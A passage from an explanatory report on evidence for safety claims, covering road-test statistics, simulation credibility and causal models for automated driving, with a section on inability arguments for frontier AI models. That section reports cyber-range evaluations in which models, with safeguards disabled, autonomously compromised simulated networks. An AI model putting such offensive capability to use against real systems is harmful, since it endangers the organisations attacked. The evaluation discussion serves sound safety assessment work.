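Some engineers propose instead to send the cars deliberately to difficult places and correct for it afterwards. Importance sampling does this by weighting each event by the frequency of its circumstances in ordinary driving divided by their frequency in the test. If fog is ten times as common in the test as in the ODD, a collision in fog counts as a tenth of a collision. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied the technique to road tests. To calculate the weights, engineers would have to describe every route by the properties that affect the detector, and they do not know all of these properties.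 They might also pick routes where failures had occurred by chance, and so reduce the driving requirement without justification.

Wrong labels can distort road test results, just as they can distort a recall figure. A collision with a pedestrian is hard to overlook, but a reviewer who relies on the car's own record of detections may approve unnecessary braking because the record shows an object on an empty street. Zero recorded events then bounds only the rate of errors that reviewers notice. Correcting for the errors they miss requires a separate estimate of how often reviewers are wrong.

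The most burdensome assumption for manufacturers is probably that the software stays the same. With conventional code, engineers can often show that a change to one function does not affect another. Retraining a neural network can alter all its weights, so a detector that has become better at detecting cyclists may have become worse at detecting children. ISO 21448 lets manufacturers reduce the driving requirement by using knowledge of earlier systems, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can shift behaviour enough to make that knowledge unrepresentative. If every retraining meant starting the driving again, a manufacturer that retrains its detector every three months would never finish an eight-month test. Replaying recorded drives through the new software avoids some of this repetition, provided that the replay is valid and the sensors have not changed.

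### Extrapolating from near misses

Collisions are rare, but near misses are common, and extreme value theory uses the common events to estimate the rare ones. Engineers choose a measure of closeness, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, and set a threshold. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values pass a sufficiently extreme threshold follow approximately one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

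*P*(*Y* > *y*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here *Y* is the amount by which an encounter passes the threshold, σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ determines how fast the tail decays. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). The engineers fit σ and ξ to the near misses and use the fitted formula to calculate the probability of a collision.

Suppose that in 500,000 km the car comes within one metre of a pedestrian 200 times without hitting anybody. A collision is then an encounter that passes the threshold by a full metre. On average, the 200 encounters pass it by 12.5 cm. Three curves with this average give very different results.

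| Shape ξ | Share of encounters under one metre that end in a collision | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 580 | one per 1.4 million km |
| 0 | 1 in 3,000 | one per 7.5 million km |
| −0.1 | 1 in 440,000 | one per 1.1 billion km |

The manufacturer would miss its limit of one in 3.85 million km if the first curve were right, and meet it easily if the last were. With only 200 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so data whose best fit was ξ = 0 could not rule out either of the other two values. Reporting the middle row's estimate without its range would be badly misleading.

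The method has worked better in practice than this might suggest. According to a review by Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and co-workers applied it to recordings of ordinary driving and obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, using far less driving than the collision-free test requires. The estimates depended heavily on the choice of closeness measure. The reviewers consider the approach very promising, although one of them, Schrimpf, has proposed a closeness measure himself.

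Extreme value theory also assumes that collisions are extreme cases of the process that produces near misses. This is plausible for late detections, because the later the car detects a pedestrian, the smaller the gap it leaves, until it leaves none. It is much less plausible when the detector never finds the pedestrian. If the network does not recognise a man carrying a mattress, the car hits him at full speed, without a series of shrinking gaps beforehand as a warning. Near misses can reveal such a failure only if the pedestrian jumps clear, and the gap then depends on the pedestrian's reactions. The method is therefore weakest for missed detections, which are the failures that distinguish a learned detector from one that is only slow.

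Betschinske and colleagues compare ten ways of reducing the amount of driving required, including extreme value analysis and sequential testing, and conclude that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

### Inability arguments

Tests of dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models are the same kind of artefact, except that the evaluators hope the model will fail. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the resulting "inability argument", that a model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm, or that the model can be trusted not to.

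The cyber case template described earlier, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, defines a risk model by a threat actor, a route to harm and a target. An example is a non-expert who uses an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The template uses proxy tasks, such as hacking exercises, to represent this ability, and then specifies how to test the AI model on them. It recommends starting with the easiest risk models, on the grounds that an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. This inference is reasonable for human hackers but riskier for AI models, whose strengths can be uneven. An AI model that fails at a beginner's exercise may still be good at something an expert finds tedious.

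The rule of three applies here too. If a model fails all 300 attempts at an attack, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1% per attempt. But at a 1% success rate, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike a driver, who tries to avoid repeating a dangerous encounter, a criminal can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Evaluators therefore have to test many more attempts than an attacker could make, or show that the model is far from succeeding.

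Evaluators also have to make a serious attempt to draw out the ability they are testing for. A refusal is not evidence of inability, so evaluators switch off safeguards where they can, and they should give the model good tools and plenty of time. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, had acknowledged that it did not tune its tests to openly released models and may have slightly underestimated them. The tests also could not show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to an inability argument because a human accomplice could supply the plan.

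The proxy task must be no harder than the real one, because failure at a harder task doesn't imply failure at an easier one. The AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The institute notes that its ranges have lacked some features of well-defended networks, including active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. A model that fails on such a range would probably fail against a real network with the same security and a team watching it. But many real networks have worse security than a hard range. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, but nearly completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from Zero Energy that the model couldn't attack small companies with weak defences.

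Finally, the case needs a margin between the model's measured ability and the dangerous level, to cover both errors in the test and improvements in how people use the model. This margin has no standard size. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the company's 226 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 100 solved challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol would have seemed comfortably below it, but the move to GPT-6 Astra would have used up nearly 80% of the margin.

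High confidence is difficult to reach because all these conditions have to hold together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a fragment of the cyber case with only seven components. If the components are independent and the claim needs all seven, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the fragment. Few judgements about what criminals will do with a model justify that much confidence.

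### How capability evidence expires

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected that range to last "for a lot longer".

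The test conditions determine what this result can support:

- Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no deliberate route to compromise. The models had to find their own.
- GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).
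- Nobody helped the models, and the evaluators had disabled their cyber safeguards.
- No security team defended the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at about 78%, but only for this network and these conditions. The result does not establish that a customer of the public model could break into a defended company, but it does rule out arguing that the model lacks the ability to compromise a hardened network without help. The test had no defenders and gave the model a small head start, and no developer could reasonably rest a safety case on those two differences. A safety case for these models has to be based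 on safeguards instead.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures remain valid evidence about that model under the test conditions. Any broader claim based on them, such as that frontier models cannot do this, no longer holds. OpenAI's assessments changed in the same way. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the "High" level of its cyber scale, below "Critical". A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that level for Astra, which it had not yet released.

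A smaller change can be enough. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A safety case that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would have applied the same evidence to both versions.

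Capability evidence can also go out of date when the model has not changed. A language model can become more dangerous when somebody writes a better program for running it in a loop, connects it to a new tool or finds that it performs better with more computing time. Testing the model again with current methods is the only direct way to find out whether this has happened.

No frontier laboratory appears to have published a risk report that states how long its capability results remain valid. A fixed date would be hard to justify, since nobody knows when the next improvement will come. Developers could more easily state what would make a result lapse: a new checkpoint, a new tool, more compute per attempt, or success by a comparable model on the same test. The cyber template already calls for developers to monitor how criminals use AI and to attach a written procedure for revising the case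 when circumstances change. If each test result also listed its lapse conditions, developers would know which claims to revisit.

Openly released models are the hardest case, because copies remain in circulation after a test result has lapsed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* therefore calls for more foresight before such a release. An inability argument for an open model has to cover tools and methods developed in later years, so it needs a larger margin. Developers of closed models have a related problem if they argue that criminals will not gain access to dangerous abilities, because open models may catch up. On The Last Ones, open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, and AISI warns that earlier gaps do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

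## What simulation results support

A manufacturer that cannot drive 11.5 million km with every new version of its software can simulate the encounters instead. Engineers can simulate a child stepping into the fog ten thousand times overnight without endangering anyone. Each run ends with a verdict, such as "stopped" or "struck", that describes what happened in the simulator. The manufacturer needs several further arguments to claim anything about real streets.

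### From a simulated pass to a claim about the road

Suppose the hypothetical car drives at 50 km/h through simulated fog with 100 metres of visibility. A pedestrian steps out, the detector finds her at 30 metres, and the car stops about 3.8 metres short of her.

The engineers' reason for choosing this scenario limits what the result can show. If they were looking for failures, they learn how the car copes with a hard case, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). Scenarios rebuilt from driving logs have a different weakness, because they contain only situations the fleet has already encountered.

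The simulator also has to produce the right fog. In uniform fog, an object's contrast at distance *d* is proportional to e^(−β*d*), where β measures the fog's density. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 30 metres away keeps e^(−0.9), or 41%, of her contrast. If the simulator's "100 metres" setting produces a visibility of 150 metres, she keeps 55%, and the detector's task is easier than it would be at 100 metres. Even if the contrast is correct, the simulator may leave out the droplets on the lens.

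Errors in the vehicle model could eliminate the 3.8-metre stopping margin. This would happen if the real wet road allowed a deceleration of only 4.2 m/s² instead of the simulated 5, or if the real brakes acted 0.27 seconds later than the simulated ones. Six more missed frames, at twenty frames a second, would also eliminate it.

Simulated pedestrians usually follow a script or a model of average behaviour, but a real one may freeze or turn back into the car's path. Replaying a recorded pedestrian does not solve this problem, because the person in the recording reacted to a different car.

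The pass criterion can also hide problems. If "stopped" means only that the car did not touch the pedestrian, a car that stops five centimetres away passes, and so does one that brakes so hard that the car behind would have hit it. Positions in the simulator are exact, while engineers on a test track have to measure them, so the same event may pass in one setting and fail in the other.

Finally, the safety claim usually covers conditions that nobody has checked physically. Suppose the engineers compared the simulator with track tests at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres, where the pedestrian, 30 metres away, keeps 74% and 55% of her contrast. The claim extends to a visibility of 100 metres, where she keeps 41%. A detector can fail abruptly somewhere between 55% and 41%, and the engineers could not predict this from the two comparisons.

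### Reaching rare events

Simulation is most attractive for events that are too rare to wait for. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision. To estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, engineers need about 100 collisions, and so about 10 million simulated encounters. Now suppose every collision comes from one situation, in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars in fog. This situation makes up one encounter in 10,000 and ends in a collision one time in ten. If the engineers simulate only this situation, they need 900 runs for the same precision, and they multiply the collision rate in those runs by 1/10,000 to get the overall rate.

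This is importance sampling again. It works better in a simulator than on the road because the engineers set every condition and can calculate the weights. They still need data from outside the simulator on how often the situation occurs on real streets. They also need outside evidence that no other situation causes collisions, because a simulator cannot rule out causes that nobody modelled.

More runs also cannot correct an error in the simulator. If the simulated encounters are as varied as the real ones and occur in the same proportions, then

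*P*(real collision) ≤ *P*(simulated collision) + *P*(simulated stop and real collision).

Engineers can estimate the first term on the right as precisely as their budget allows. Measuring the second, the rate of false passes, requires paired encounters, each run both in the simulator and with a real car. To show with 97.5% confidence that false passes are rarer than one in 3,850, assuming nothing else about the simulator, the manufacturer would need about 14,200 pairs without a false pass. It needed as many staged encounters without a simulator, so the simulator would have saved no physical testing.

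Any saving therefore depends on an argument that the simulator's errors stay small between the points where engineers checked them. This argument is good for the brakes because the physics is simple and engineers can measure the error in metres instead of counting passes. If the simulated and real stopping points never differ by more than half a metre in fifty varied trials, a 3.8-metre margin looks safe. The detector has no similarly simple physics to support the argument, and two images that look alike to an engineer may produce different outputs from the network.

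### How researchers measure the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour in the physical world. Lambertenghi and colleagues define it more broadly, to include differences in what the sensors record and in the models of roads and traffic. For their October 2026 survey, they searched 4,195 publications and analysed 235 studies that measure or try to narrow the gap. They divide a test into six components, each real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, perception, localisation, the car's physical response, and the computer that runs the driving software. A test can therefore combine a real car with virtual pedestrians, or a real computer with simulated images.

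The most common method is to compare matched simulated and real cases directly, which 132 studies do. The studies differ in what they compare, and one study may appear in several rows of the table.

| What the researchers compared | Studies | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | 107 | Detection rate, image similarity |
| Driving behaviour | 96 | Speed, path |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 | Acceleration, steering |
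| Safety outcomes | 34 | Collisions, time to collision |

Only 61 studies use measures from more than one row, and three use all four. Just eight report how often the car passed or failed, or how often a driver had to take over. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the early part of the causal chain from differences in the images, to changes in the car's behaviour, to changes in the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to test each step.

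Without those tests, a smaller measured gap may have no effect on safety conclusions. Engineers can make simulated images much more realistic without changing where the car brakes. Conversely, a delay of 0.3 seconds looks minor in a comparison of speeds but turns the stop at the start of this section into a collision. Improving one model also does not improve the others, so a test with a better camera model may still include pedestrians who behave unrealistically. Engineers sometimes check one simulator against another, but both can contain the same mistake.

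The survey counts publications but does not rank them by quality. It can show that researchers seldom trace a discrepancy's effect on the verdict, but not how often a discrepancy would have changed the verdict.

### Equal failure rates in different situations

Suppose the manufacturer stages 1,000 difficult encounters with a dummy pedestrian on a test track and reproduces each one in its simulator. A fog machine supplies the fog for 200 of the track encounters.

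| Weather | Encounters | Collisions on the track | Collisions in simulation | Encounters with a collision in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 4 (0.5%) | 16 (2%) | 0 |
| Fog | 200 | 16 (8%) | 4 (2%) | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) | 2 |

The overall collision rates match exactly, but the simulator reproduced only two of the 20 real collisions. The two verdicts agree in 964 of 1,000 encounters, fewer than the 980 in which a simulator that never reported a collision would agree.

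Now suppose the safety case claims that the car hits the dummy in fewer than 5% of such encounters in fog. The claim is false, because the rate on the track is 8%. Yet the simulation appears to support it, with four collisions in 200 encounters and a 95% upper bound of about 4.5%. Fog also makes a collision sixteen times as likely on the track, but an analyst who had only the simulation would conclude that it makes no difference, since the simulated rate is 2% in both kinds of weather.

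How closely the simulator's overall rate matches the real one depends on the mix of weather in the test. If fog accounts for 2% of encounters, as in the braking case, the real rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 8%, or about 0.65%. The simulator gives 2%, which overstates the risk about threefold. In a valley where half of all encounters happen in fog, the real rate is 4.25%, and the simulator understates it by more than half. A manufacturer could truthfully call its simulator pessimistic for the average street while relying on it for a claim about fog, where it is dangerously optimistic.

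The pairs also show that a simulated pass in fog is weak evidence that the real car will stop. When the real car stops in fog, the simulated car stops in 182 of 184 cases (98.9%). When the real car hits the dummy, the simulated car still stops in 14 of 16 cases (87.5%). A pass is therefore only 1.13 times as likely when the real car stops as when it hits the dummy. It scores 0.05 on Good's measure, even less than the 0.09 of the engineer's clear-weather test.

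Such a simulator saves hardly any track tests either. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention Sim2Val, which uses pairs of simulated and real outcomes to improve an estimate of real performance through control variates, a standard statistical technique. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of ρ and simulated runs cost nothing, the number of physical tests needed for a given precision falls by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.9 would save 81% of the tests, but the correlation in this example is 0.08, which saves less than 1%.

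The manufacturer could correct the fog model, remove fog from the ODD, or support the fog claim with track tests alone. If it corrects the model, it needs new pairs to check the correction, because engineers can tune a simulator until it reproduces the old ones.

### Mechanism parity

Even if a detector fails in the same way on real and simulated images in matching weather, it may rely on different visual evidence in each. It might find real pedestrians by their shape and simulated ones by a crisp outline that the simulator's fog fails to blur. The two results would then agree at the fog densities tested but could differ in thicker fog. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) test whether a perception system relies on the same visual evidence in both kinds of image.

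Their method looks for the smallest change to an image that would shift the system's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change form a "decisive map" *M*. The researchers make one map for the real image and one for its synthetic counterpart, average each over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and calculate the mean squared difference:

DFF = (1/256) Σ (*M*ᵣ − *M*ₛ)²

DFF stands for decisive-feature fidelity, but despite the name, a low value means the maps are similar. A second measure groups the decisive pixels by object type, such as road, pole or sky, to show which cues have gained or lost importance.

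The data consist of 96 real images from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, each matched with a frame from a computer-generated copy of the same drive. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic version of every scene. Three fixed perception systems then processed the images. One predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable area, and one finds lane lines. This gave 2,880 comparisons (96 × 10 × 3).

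The rank correlations between output agreement and DFF were much weaker than −1. If similar outputs implied similar evidence, high agreement would go with a low DFF, and the correlations would be close to −1.

| Perception system | Correlation of output agreement with DFF | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 |

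On 60 more pairs from two other scenes, all three correlations were between −0.07 and −0.02. Image similarity and the distance between the networks' internal features also predicted DFF poorly on the main set.

A weak correlation could mean that DFF measures noise, so Safaei and colleagues built a case in which they knew which part of the image the system used. They retrained one copy of the steering system to read the angle from a small patch planted in a corner of the image, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 test frames, output agreement with the original system could not distinguish the two copies, since both scored 0.66. DFF could, as the first copy's DFF from the original was 2.1 times the second copy's. The first copy's decisive map also concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level.

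This is good evidence that the problem can occur and that the method can detect it, at least for steering. It is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons, or 14.8%, the synthetic image looked good by the usual measures while the decisive evidence had moved. But "good" here is a ranking within the benchmark, and 13.5% of comparisons would fall into this group even if the two properties were unrelated. The generators were also poor simulators in absolute terms, and a manufacturer would reject most of their images before examining mechanisms. On scales from 0 to 1, average output agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines, and three of the ten generators produced badly distorted scenes.

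The maps are also uncertain. When the researchers located the decisive pixels with another standard method, the two sets of DFF values agreed well for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The planted patch worked as a test only for steering, so the best validation of DFF comes from a system on which the two methods disagree. Training the generators to reduce DFF did not improve them significantly, although an earlier study by the same researchers had reported an improvement.

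Safaei and colleagues propose that a mismatch can be a reason to block or investigate a simulation result, but that a match removes only one reason for doubt. This asymmetric rule seems right. The check also takes little computing time, about 50 minutes for the whole benchmark. It would still need development for the braking car, because the study covers neither fog nor pedestrian detection.

### How a credibility assessment works

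A credibility assessment is a documented judgement that a simulation is good enough to support a particular claim. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum for vehicle rules, included credibility assessment in its guidelines on a New Assessment/Test Method. The method combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. An assessment for the braking car might run as follows.

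1. The manufacturer states which claims the simulator will support and describes its models, their limits and the conditions they cover.
2. Engineers verify the software. For example, a simulated car that brakes at a constant rate should stop where the formula predicts.
3. They validate the models by running matched track tests. They compare the distance at which the detector first finds the pedestrian, the car's speed as it brakes, the stopping point and the verdict.
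4. They estimate the remaining error and argue that it stays acceptable in conditions they did not test, such as thicker fog.
5. An assessor accepts the simulator for some claims, restricts it to certain conditions or rejects it.

The tolerance in the third step should depend on the claim. If the detector finds the pedestrian at 30 metres, an error of one metre in the stopping point does not change the verdict. If it finds her at 27 metres, the margin is only 0.8 metres, and the same error can make the simulation report a pass where there would be a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving a verdict unresolved when a plausible discrepancy could reverse it. This is more useful than a single accuracy figure for the whole simulator because it shows which cases need track tests.

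Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has a virtual-testing protocol that combines qualification of the simulation model with physical verification. Within a specified procedure, the protocol permits idealised perception, meaning that the simulated car may receive better information about its surroundings than real sensors would supply. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that such a qualification supports a bounded assessment but does not establish that perception is robust. In the braking case, such a result could support the sub-claim that the car stops within 30 metres of a detection, but not the sub-claim that the detector finds people in fog.

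### What the UN rules require

In June 2026 the UNECE forum adopted two instruments that set common rules for automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must run audited safety management systems and ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria". One of the instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, was still legally a draft in early December. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries bound by the underlying agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Countries can write the parallel instrument, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into their own law.

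GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, records a co-chair's explanation that both draft instruments rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London reads the draft global regulation as requiring manufacturers to document each simulation toolchain's scope, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its errors numerically and explain any discrepancy with real tests. The draft likewise sets no minimum fidelity for simulation and asks for quality in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and gains if simulation is compulsory, but that interest gives him little reason to report that the draft requires no particular accuracy.

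The manufacturer therefore proposes a tolerance and defends it, and the approval authority or its technical service decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. A European Commission paper of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), says they may choose scenarios based on the safety case and may run them virtually, within the toolchain's scope. However, a virtual test run on the manufacturer's own simulator can repeat that simulator's errors. In the worked example, it would reproduce the 2% collision rate in fog, and only a track test would reveal the 8% rate.

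Much of the practical detail remains unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British delegation listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 in autumn 2026 that have no specific provision for assessing them. GlobalAutoRegs also notes that separate UN talks on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle regulations have open issues including credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins. Industry has begun to fill in some of the detail. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) sets out how to document a sensor model's credibility within the simulator that runs it. The simulator matters for the braking car because a camera model validated with one simulator's fog may perform differently with another's.

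## How causal world models are built and used

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each one arises from its causes. Analysts use it to calculate what would happen if they deliberately changed one variable, such as a vehicle's speed. In a simulator, engineers can test such a change directly by running the same encounter at two speeds. On the road, each encounter happens only once, and the driving software sets the speed partly because of the weather. Driving records therefore mix the effect of speed with the effect of fog, and a structural causal model can separate them.

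### Variables, arrows, equations and noise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the theory behind causal models. A minimal model of the braking car has three variables: the weather (clear or fog), the speed (slow or fast) and the outcome (collision or none). A causal graph joins them with arrows from cause to effect, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Weather has an arrow to speed, because the software slows the car in fog, and an arrow to outcome, because the detector works less well in fog. Speed also has an arrow to outcome.

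An arrow means only that a direct influence is possible. A missing arrow rules that influence out, so the real assumptions are in the missing arrows, as Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*.

The equations turn the graph into a model that can produce numbers. Suppose that the car works in a foggy town, where 20% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. It drives slowly in 90% of the fog encounters and 20% of the clear ones. The equations could then be:

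- fog is present when *U*₁ is below 0.2;
- the car drives slowly when *U*₂ is below 0.9 in fog, or below 0.2 in clear weather;
- the car hits the pedestrian when *U*₃ is below the collision risk for that weather and speed.

Each *U* is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. These background terms, or noise, represent everything the model leaves out, such as how alert the pedestrian is. If darkness both slowed the car and made collisions more likely, *U*₂ and *U*₃ would no longer be independent, and the analysts would have to add darkness as a variable.

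### Observing a speed and setting it

The invented collision risks are in the third column of the table below. The last column multiplies them by the number of encounters.

| Weather and speed | Encounters, out of a million | Collisions per million such encounters | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, slow | 160,000 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Clear, fast | 640,000 | 4 | 2.56 |
| Fog, slow | 180,000 | 5 | 0.90 |
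| Fog, fast | 20,000 | 40 | 0.80 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 4.42 | 4.42 |

An analyst who sorts the records by speed finds 3.36 collisions in 660,000 fast encounters (5.1 per million) and 1.06 in 340,000 slow ones (3.1 per million). Fast driving appears 1.6 times as dangerous as slow driving.

To find the effect of speed, the analyst has to intervene, which means setting the variable instead of observing it. In the model, this involves deleting the equation for speed and putting a fixed value in its place. Pearl writes the operation as do(speed = fast). The weather equation stays the same, so 20% of encounters still happen in fog:

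- risk with speed set to fast: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2 per million;
- risk with speed set to slow: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 per million.

The ratio is now 6.2. The observed ratio of 1.6 cannot be the effect of speed in any weather, because fast driving multiplies the risk by four in clear conditions and by eight in fog. The observed ratio is so low because fog makes up 53% of the slow encounters and only 3% of the fast ones, so comparing slow with fast driving largely compares fog with clear weather. Fog is a confounder, a common cause of the two things the analyst wants to relate.

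A manufacturer that relied on the observed figures might stop slowing the car down, expecting the overall risk to rise from 4.42 to 5.1 per million, when it would actually rise to 11.2. The model can also estimate the effect of more selective changes. If the car always drove slowly in fog and behaved as before in clear weather, only the 20,000 encounters in the fourth row would change. Their expected collisions would fall from 0.80 to 0.10, reducing the overall risk from 4.42 to 3.72 per million.

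The general formula for such a calculation is

*P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σₛ *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = *s*) *P*(*S* = *s*).

Here *X* is the speed, *Y* the outcome and *S* the weather. The observed rate weights the same four risks by *P*(*S* = *s* | *X* = *x*), the share of each kind of weather at that speed. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, the variables used as *S* must block every path between *X* and *Y* that begins with an arrow into *X*, and none of them may be an effect of *X*. Weather qualifies, but stopping distance does not, because speed affects it. Comparing only encounters with equal stopping distances would remove much of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

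Analysts can use this formula only if someone recorded the weather. Otherwise they could run an experiment in which the software sets the speed at random. But Koopmann and colleagues consider such experiments in real traffic ethical only if engineers expect them to reduce the danger or leave it unchanged. Nobody may create black ice on a public road to measure its effect. Experiments on a test track avoid this objection, but their results apply to public roads only if the same causes operate in both places.

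Accident investigators often ask about a single event, such as whether a car that hit somebody while driving fast in fog would also have done so at low speed. In the model, the fast car hits somebody in fog when *U*₃ is below 40 in a million, and the slow car does so when *U*₃ is below 5 in a million. One in eight of the fast car's collisions in fog would therefore have happened at low speed too. This counterfactual answer depends on the form of the equation, which implies that the fast car would hit every pedestrian whom the slow car hits. The risks alone show only that low speed would have prevented at least seven in eight of these collisions.

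### Causal models in hazard analysis

Safety engineers already trace causes with fault trees, which start from a harmful event and work down to basic events combined through AND and OR gates. The usual way to calculate a fault tree's probabilities assumes that the basic events are independent. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, compare fault trees with causal Bayesian networks, in which tables of probabilities replace the equations of a structural causal model. They recommend having experts draw the graph and filling in the tables from data, because experts understand mechanisms better than they estimate probabilities.

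Their example is a perception system with two sensors, with realistic but invented data. The first sensor has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and the second with distant objects and dense traffic. The system rarely misses an object unless both sensors do. But dense traffic also hides objects from the first sensor, so it can weaken both sensors at once. The fault tree cannot represent this link because it treats dense traffic and hidden objects as independent.

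Another difference comes from the gates. In the fault tree, the system misses an object only when traffic is dense, so removing dense traffic would eliminate every miss. In the network, the system also occasionally misses objects in lighter traffic, and removing dense traffic reduces misses by a factor of 3.6. A developer who relied on the tree would greatly overestimate the benefit of keeping the car out of dense traffic.

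Engineers get different results from the network depending on whether they observe a variable or intervene on it. When they observe that nothing hides the object, misses are 2.5 times rarer than average. Intervening to set occlusion to "none" makes misses only 2.0 times rarer, because part of the observed difference comes from lighter traffic and larger objects.

The network can also show which sensor to improve. Gansch and colleagues set traffic to "high" along one causal path and to "low" along the other. Traffic keeps 82% of its total effect when it is high only for the second sensor, and 2% when it acts only by hiding objects from the first. So protecting the second sensor from dense traffic would remove about 98% of the effect, and protecting the first from the additional occlusion would remove about 18%. These two figures add up to more than 100% because some misses require both sensors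 to fail, so fixing either sensor prevents them.

A smaller example in the same paper is a camera-based detector that works best in sunshine. Sunny scenes also tend to be bright. The paper's probability tables give the following miss rates.

| Light on the object | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.9% |

Engineers who read the observed rates as causal effects would brighten the camera images before passing them to the detector. Gansch and colleagues calculate that one such adjustment would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while moving images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. These differences are small, but the more important finding is that relying on the observed rates would lead engineers to make the wrong change. The calculation assumes that brightening an image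 digitally has the same effect as shining more light on the object, but a real camera would also amplify the noise in a dark image.

### From an icy road to an operating limit

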